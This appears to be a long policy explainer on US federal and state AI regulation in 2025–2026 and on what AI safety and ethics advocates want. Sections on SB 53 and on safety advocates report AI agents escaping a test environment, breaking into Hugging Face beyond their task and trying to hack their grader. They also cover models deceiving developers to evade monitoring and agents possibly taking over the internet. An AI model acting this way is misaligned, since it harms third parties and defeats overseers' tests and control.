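# Why the United States has struggled to pass binding AI regulation, and what AI safety and AI ethics advocates want from it

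## How federal AI rules are made, and what is in force

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known AI statute Congress has passed, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, deals only with intimate images published without consent. Otherwise, companies that build or use AI are subject to older laws on discrimination, fraud and unsafe products, a growing number of state laws, and presidential decisions. The European Union has had an AI Act since 2024, which AFP (2026) describes as binding rules for high-risk systems, with safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

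AI safety advocates worry most about catastrophe from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of it or people using it to kill large numbers of others. AI ethics advocates are more concerned with problems caused by AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and harm to workers and children. Both groups want binding federal rules, meaning requirements that a court or agency can enforce with penalties or orders.

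### From pledge to statute

The federal government has four main ways to steer AI companies. They differ in who can enforce them and how easy they are to undo.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Companies, sometimes together with the White House | Nobody directly | Any company that walks away |
| Executive order | The president | The president, over federal agencies; over companies only where a statute gives that power | The president or a successor, in a day; a court; Congress |
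| Agency rule | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | The agency, usually with fines or orders that courts can review | The agency, by repeating the procedure; a court; Congress |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Whoever Congress names in it | Congress; a court, if the statute violates the Constitution |

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the agencies he runs. An agency rule can bind companies directly, but the agency needs a statute behind it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency must also normally publish a draft, take public comments and respond to them, which often takes more than a year. A later administration has to go through the same steps to repeal the rule. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so an agency that stretched an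 old law to cover AI could well lose in court.

A statute is the hardest of the four to make and to undo. Congress also decides in the statute who can enforce it: an agency, the Justice Department, state attorneys general, or injured people, who can be given the right to sue (a "private right of action").

An executive order can be undone quickly, as President Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 was. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report safety test results for their largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. (Several later bills use the same threshold to define a "frontier model", one of the most capable general AI models.) In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required these reports regularly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January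 2025, his first day back in office.

### The path of a bill

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, it goes to a committee. Most bills go no further, because the chair decides whether to hold a hearing and whether members can amend the text and vote on it. In the House, a bill that leaves committee needs a place on the schedule, which the majority party's leaders control, and then a simple majority vote.

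The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but senators can prolong debate, and ending it takes a separate vote called cloture, which normally needs 60 of the 100 senators. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a contested bill needs votes from both. Senators can also pass a bill without a vote by unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks this.

Both chambers of Congress have to pass the same text. The president then signs the bill or vetoes it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A bill expires if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress, and its sponsors must start again. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

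A bill that has passed only one chamber still expires when the Congress ends. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit digital forgeries sue the people who knowingly make or spread them, passed the Senate on 13 January 2026. As of June, the House had not voted on it, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills. Most of the other bills on the list had only been introduced. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis from the same summer by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also describes many AI bills and little movement toward enacting them.

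### Older laws that reach AI

Congress wrote most of the binding federal law that now applies to AI long before AI was sold commercially. These statutes govern acts, such as refusing someone a job or a loan, and they apply whether a person or software carries out the act.

Existing federal laws apply to AI, most clearly in employment. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a suit by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces job discrimination law, over recruiting software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a bank to give a rejected applicant specific reasons, even if the bank's model is too complicated to explain.

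Consumer law reaches further, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any "unfair or deceptive" business practice. In December 2023 it brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. Medicine has the strictest rules, and companies need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration before they can sell many kinds of diagnostic AI. A small part of the AI market therefore already operates under licensing required by statute.

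Product liability, the law on injuries from defective goods, is mostly state law, and courts are still working out whether it covers chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward on the theory that its app was a product. The companies in the case later agreed to settle, so no higher court ruled on the question. Criminal law applies too. In a June 2026 executive order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. That instruction relies entirely on existing criminal statutes.

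This law applies mostly to deployers, such as employers, banks or shops that use an AI system on people, and less to the developers that build the system. It also applies mainly after harm has occurred. Outside special fields such as medicine, no federal statute requires a developer to check before release whether a general model would help someone build a weapon, a gap that safety advocates want to fill.

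Ethics advocates object instead that enforcement depends on who holds office. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which rely on a practice's unequal results as evidence of discrimination and don't require proof of intent. These are often the most practical cases to bring over biased software, since a program has no intentions. Rejected job applicants can still sue on this theory, but they have to pay for lawyers and obtain the evidence themselves.

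### A narrow statute that passed

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is the only enacted law on Steptoe's list. It makes publishing intimate images of a person without consent a federal crime, including realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, the FTC has been able to penalise platforms that fail to comply.

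The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2. Its narrow scope probably helped. Nobody in Congress wanted to defend the conduct, the victims were easy to identify, and the duties fall on the people who post images and the platforms that host them. The bill places no new duty on the company that trained the image generator, so Congress did not have to decide how much to restrain AI development.

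### The June 2026 order on early access

Trump returned to office promising to keep government out of the AI industry's way, and in December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws. His next major order, on 2 June 2026, took a different approach. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, traces that order to April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at cybersecurity and therefore at hacking.

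Executive Order 14409 has parts that bind, but they bind the government. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet, lists instructions to agencies to harden their own networks and to help hospitals, banks and utilities get AI tools for defence. The part that concerns developers is an offer, and it works in steps:

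1. The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks of how capable a model is at cyber operations.
2. Developers may measure their models against them. The results identify which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. Those partners then get the model early, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

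*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Ropes & Gray, calls this the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. Industry had shaped the order's terms. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, says that a May draft allowed the government 90 days and that some companies wanted 14. *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), by the news site Semafor, reports that Politico called the cut to 30 days a victory for the companies.

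Trump also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking the law. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order created the framework for a workable system but was flawed because it left that framework optional.

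The details went into a separate framework, which agencies had to design by 1 August. The administration reportedly finished it in early August, but it was still unpublished in mid-October. At that time, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and who may read it.

### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls restrict sending sensitive goods, software or know-how to other countries or to foreign nationals, and breaking them can bring heavy fines and prison. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

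Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans, probably because an online company has no quick way to sort its customers by nationality. Both models became available again on 1 July.

Observers disagree about the motive. An essay in *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, attributes the decision to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that the model had seriously alarmed anyone and points to a long feud between the administration and Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to the military use of its models. The Defense Department had been trying since February to label the company a "supply chain risk". Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that distrusts the administration's motives, says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and another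 president might have done something similar.

The effect on other developers is easier to see. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the company said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy RANE. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

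### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, who also wrote the October article on the framework, makes the fullest case that these events amount to a licensing system Congress never voted for. He grants that no single step is a licence and bases his argument on their combined effect. He argues that officials secretly set the standard for powerful models and have a say in who gets a model early and when the public gets it. In his account, what happened to Anthropic serves as a threat, so a "request" to OpenAI two weeks later hardly needed any force behind it.

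People with different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation essay is particularly persuasive because its author had argued in early June, before the export controls, that the supposedly voluntary programme would turn out to be compulsory approval. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

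The White House rejects the licensing label. An official told CNBC that the administration does not provide approvals for private companies' releases, and the text of the order supports that. A licensing system normally includes a rule against acting without a licence, published criteria, a decision on each application and some way to appeal. The Food and Drug Administration's system for medical AI has all of these. There is no known rule against releasing a frontier model without permission, and the public evidence of officials holding back a release comes from two companies within a single month. An analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

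That last argument is weaker than it looks. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes export controls and exempts most decisions about them from the usual court review of agency action. A company could still claim that officials had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it would be suing the department that controls its access to foreign customers. When a company agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, there is no order for a judge to strike down. No statute authorizes the review before release, but so far the government has not needed one.

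"Licensing" is thus a fair description of how GPT-5.6 reached the public, but not of the law. A developer that released a covered model tomorrow without telling anyone would violate no published rule, though it would be taking a risk that nobody outside the government can measure. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* may describe this better, as case-by-case interventions in an industry the White House says it will not regulate.

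The arrangement also differs from what most of its critics want. Transformer notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He worries that leaving the power informal would allow favouritism. Under secret rules, he writes, an administration could count the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one. It could also hold back one company's model while letting through a rival's in which the president's family had invested. He does not allege that either has happened.

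### The September 2026 accord

Pressure on the White House had grown by late September after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives and signed a voluntary pledge with them, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The other signers are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

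The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially around cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
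- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- have an independent committee of its board of directors oversee the work and receive the reports.

The accord, as reported, has no penalty for a company that breaks these promises. Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it, and he was considering a board of about ten people to police AI safety, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Without a statute, such a board could criticise a company but not fine it. The FTC could in theory treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", in a case about a pact the president had signed.

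In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The reporters also noted that the companies were already doing, or had previously pledged, some of what they promised. Outside audits could still add something if the auditors get real access and are free to report bad news.

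The signers wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, though only Congress could fully write them into law. Earlier the same day, Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails".

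## State AI laws: what they require and whom they cover

Most of the binding rules written specifically for AI in the United States are state laws. Some apply to the companies that build the most powerful models, and others to employers, lenders and landlords who use software to make decisions about people. Many more cover a single product or practice, such as chatbots for children or fake images. When technology executives signed the September accord at the White House, California law already required the largest developers to do part of what the executives promised, such as setting up internal procedures for managing catastrophic risks.

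State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but the number that passed depends on which measures are counted. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that 38 states adopted or enacted that year, including resolutions, study commissions and rules for state agencies' own use of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's count is the better guide to how much new law companies face, because it includes only bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI. It found 210 such bills in 42 states, of which about 20 passed.

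### Safety laws for frontier developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It is a narrower successor to SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, reuse most of SB 53's definitions and duties. As of early December 2026, only the California law is in force. The other two start to apply on 1 January 2027.

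All three laws define a frontier model by the computing threshold in Biden's order, 10^26 operations, and count any later fine-tuning towards it. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that trains an equally large model has lighter duties, and a model below the computing threshold is exempt however capable it is. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too. The state's technology department must therefore recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

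A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

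A large developer has four main duties:

1. It publishes a safety framework, which explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its models from theft. It then has to follow that framework.
2. When it releases a new model, it publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them.
3. It regularly sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses inside the company, normally every three months.
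4. It reports "critical safety incidents" to the state.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
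| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership filing with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
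| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. None of the laws gives injured people a new right to sue, and SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause, according to a California State Senate press release. The laws also don't set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. Instead, each company has to describe its own limits and keep to them.

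Earlier versions of the California and New York laws went further. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. In New York, the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and legislators agreed to replace it with a text close to California's. The final version lets the new oversight office make rules, so New York could add detail without passing another law.

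Illinois, by contrast, requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature initially passed a similar requirement, which was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. *Show Your Work* also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the industry's campaign against the Illinois bill.

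Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the statute, including with the framework the developer wrote for itself, so a company with a weak framework could pass. But an auditor with access to internal documents could find out whether the company ran the tests it claims, which outsiders can't do from a published summary.

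### SB 53's first year

The first serious test of California's incident rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local).

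The law's wording makes that outcome unsurprising. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Property damage counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means damage of more than $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also trigger a report, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. An AI agent can break into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions.

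The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have helped, because both states copied California's definition almost word for word. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed.

In a separate dispute, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times by not following its own framework. OpenAI published the framework, which the law requires, in May 2026. In it, the company promised to assess each new model in four categories (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to give it a risk tier from one to three in each. The Midas Project says OpenAI then released models in June, July and September without publishing any tiers.

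*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" in its compliance. The company had published assessments under an older internal policy, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had given its GPT-6 Astra model that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project replies that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. This seems harder for OpenAI to answer, because a company must follow the framework it has published. But the allegation comes from a critic, and only California's attorney general can take it to court, where three violations would carry a maximum penalty of $3 million.

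Without SB 53, however, the complaint would have had no legal basis. Since 2026, a company that ignores its own safety policy may be breaking the law as well as a promise. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the free-market American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues also defend the approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. They argue that companies should design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims, and that the resulting evidence will help legislators write better rules later.

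So far, California has trusted AI developers more than it has checked them. SB 53 does not require audits, and the state's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. Ziosi and colleagues want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents. By mid-September 2026, Newsom had signed new legislation on independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

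### Colorado and decisions about people

In May 2024, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a law regulating AI used to help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. Lawyers and journalists called it the first comprehensive state AI law, but it never took effect.

The 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects groups defined by traits such as race, sex, age or disability. Deployers of "high-risk" systems would have had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. They would also have had to tell people when AI played a substantial part in a decision, explain a rejection and offer an appeal, with human review where possible. Only the attorney general could have enforced the act.

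Technology companies opposed Colorado's act from the start, and many in the industry warned that businesses would avoid the state, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Consumer groups wanted to keep strong protections. Polis, a Democrat, also had doubts and urged legislators to revise the act when he signed it.

They tried in the spring of 2025 and failed. That August, in a special session, they delayed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in federal court, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it while legislators worked on a replacement. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old act was due to start.

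The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the retreat to wider worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the European Union's decision to delay parts of its own AI Act. Those pressures probably contributed, but they can't fully explain it. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that Colorado's legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024, well before Trump returned to office.

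Colorado's new law applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions in employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. It concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review. It drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026), along with the requirements for risk programmes and yearly impact assessments. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a contract between a software vendor and an employer, for example, can no longer make one party cover the costs of the other's own discriminatory use or design of such a tool.

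Colorado's older civil rights laws still prohibit discrimination by software. The 2024 act would have required companies to search for bias before anyone complained. The new act leaves that search to rejected applicants, who learn that software was involved and can ask for a human to review the decision, but have no impact assessment to request in court as evidence of discrimination.

Notice also works only if companies admit that the law applies to them, and experience with an older New York City law suggests that many won't. Since July 2023 the city has required employers to commission and publish a yearly bias audit of software that substantially helps them choose whom to hire or promote. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have used such software. But the employer decides whether its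 software plays a large enough part to fall under the law, and outsiders can't easily check. Colorado's phrase "materially influence" may cause the same problem.

Other states have regulated AI at work without copying Colorado. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. Connecticut now requires employers announcing mass layoffs to tell the state's labor department whether AI played a part, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. California's legislature passed SB 947 in 2026, a bill to stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Tobey and colleagues wrote in mid-September that no other state had such a ban and that the bill was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. On 30 September he signed a group of worker protections that his office's announcement, *California's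 nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes as the first of their kind in the country.

### Disclosure, deepfakes and chatbots

Legislators have found narrower laws easier to pass. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound, to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must include where the data came from and whether any of it is copyrighted or personal. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 and has no minimum size, so it applies to many more companies than SB 53. But it sets no penalty of its own, and the summary can be so vague that an author who suspects a company copied her novel may learn only that its data included books.

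SB 942, also from California, is meant to help people recognise synthetic media. It covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio the systems create, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool that detects the provider's own marker. Violations cost $5,000 a day. Legislators moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026. Someone who wants to deceive people can still use a model from a provider that adds no marker.

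Nearly every state now has a law on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Most of these laws deal with sexual images and overlap with the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. More than half of the states also have laws on deepfakes in elections. Those laws are harder to defend in court because they restrict political speech, and a federal judge struck down two of California's in August 2025.

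The newest group of laws covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for responding when a user talks about suicide, and must remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a breach of the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, a right that none of the frontier safety laws grants. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom added further protections for children in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions.

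### Texas and the question of intent

Both Democrats and Republicans have passed state AI laws. Texas, where Republicans hold the governorship and both legislative chambers, passed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) in 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The first draft resembled Colorado's 2024 act, with impact assessments and duties for high-risk systems. After industry objected, its sponsor replaced it with a much shorter list of prohibitions.

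TRAIGA forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes, or to discriminate unlawfully. It also bars government bodies from using AI to give people "social scores" and requires them to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The attorney general must give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Fines run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, and up to $200,000 for one it couldn't. The law also created a programme in which companies can test AI products for up to three years with some state rules suspended.

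Texas's law, TRAIGA, differs from Illinois's employment law mainly in requiring intent. Suppose a hiring program rejects far more women than men because it learned from the records of a mostly male workforce. In Illinois, a rejected woman could bring a claim based on that effect. Under TRAIGA, unequal results alone don't prove an intent to discriminate, so the Texas attorney general would need evidence that the company meant to exclude women. Few companies intend to do so, and even fewer put that intent in writing. The Texas law is therefore unlikely to reach the kind of bias that most worries ethics advocates, although older federal and state employment laws still apply.

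### Why states could act, and what they can't do

When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, he said many in Washington are "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation, the Daily Herald reported. But the same companies also lobby in state capitals, and they won large concessions in California, New York and Colorado.

Political structure explains more of why states have passed AI laws while Congress has struggled to. In 2026 a single party held the governorship and both legislative chambers in 39 states, including California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and Texas. Most state chambers can end debate by a simple majority, though Nebraska's requires 33 of its 49 legislators. A majority party that wants an AI law can usually pass one without the other party's votes. Republicans have held the presidency and both chambers of Congress since January 2025, but they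 still need Democratic votes in the Senate to pass most bills. They also disagree among themselves about AI, so a lower Senate threshold might not have been enough.

Where one party controlled the state government, the arguments over how strict the laws should be took place within that party and often involved the governor. Newsom, Hochul and Polis, all Democrats, vetoed, narrowed or replaced bills that Democratic legislatures had sent them. Each governs a state that wants to attract or keep technology companies, and a company can threaten to leave Colorado much more easily than it can threaten to leave the United States.

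The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created essentially a national framework for frontier AI. This is largely true of requirements to publish documents, because a safety framework posted for Californians is available to everyone, and large developers are unlikely to give up three of the country's biggest markets to avoid posting one. It is less true of laws on hiring, lending or chatbots, because a company can offer different versions of its service in Colorado and Wyoming.

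States can't impose export controls, run classified tests of a model's ability to attack computer networks or negotiate limits on AI with China. All three frontier laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out much military use. State laws must also respect the Constitution's protection of speech and its limits on burdening trade between states. Congress can override state laws, and a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would do so for three years for those that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models.

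## What AI safety advocates want: rules for the most powerful models

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to set their own safety limits and keep to them. Many AI safety advocates supported these laws but think they fall far short. They want someone outside the company to decide how safe a model must be, and many want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Some want to ban building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, until researchers know how to control it.

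### The argument for acting before harm occurs

The case for these rules starts with how fast AI is improving. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can't fully check that figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year on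 the current path.

Developers can't guarantee what their systems will do. Amodei's main example is OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" that judged their performance, which is a problem for any safety policy built on testing, because a good result is worthless if the model tampered with the test. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

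The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries about a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies. Within 6 to 12 months, he thinks, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A lawsuit could not repair harm on that scale. The company responsible might go bankrupt long before it had paid, and no court can bring back people killed by an engineered virus or retrieve a stolen model that criminals have already copied. Safety advocates therefore aren't satisfied with laws that take effect after an injury.

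A careful company could hold back voluntarily, but it would risk losing ground to its rivals. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

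That delay also shows that a rich company can slow down a little without a law. Companies have kept larger promises less reliably. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses all three leading developers of walking back or working around their safety commitments in the past two years. Advocates conclude that only a rule covering every leading developer can keep caution from putting a company at a competitive disadvantage.

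Safety advocates also want the rule in place before an emergency, because a regulator needs time to hire experts and learn how to test models. In June Amodei wrote that many advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on transparency laws, limits on chip exports and collecting data about jobs. He now thinks those measures are not enough.

### Whether the fears are speculative

Critics object that this argument extrapolates from a break-in that hurt nobody to an unprecedented catastrophe. Some also suspect a commercial motive. When Amodei called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would face new accusations of using frightening scenarios as marketing or seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance.

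Amodei accepts part of the objection. He thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he argues a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the danger.

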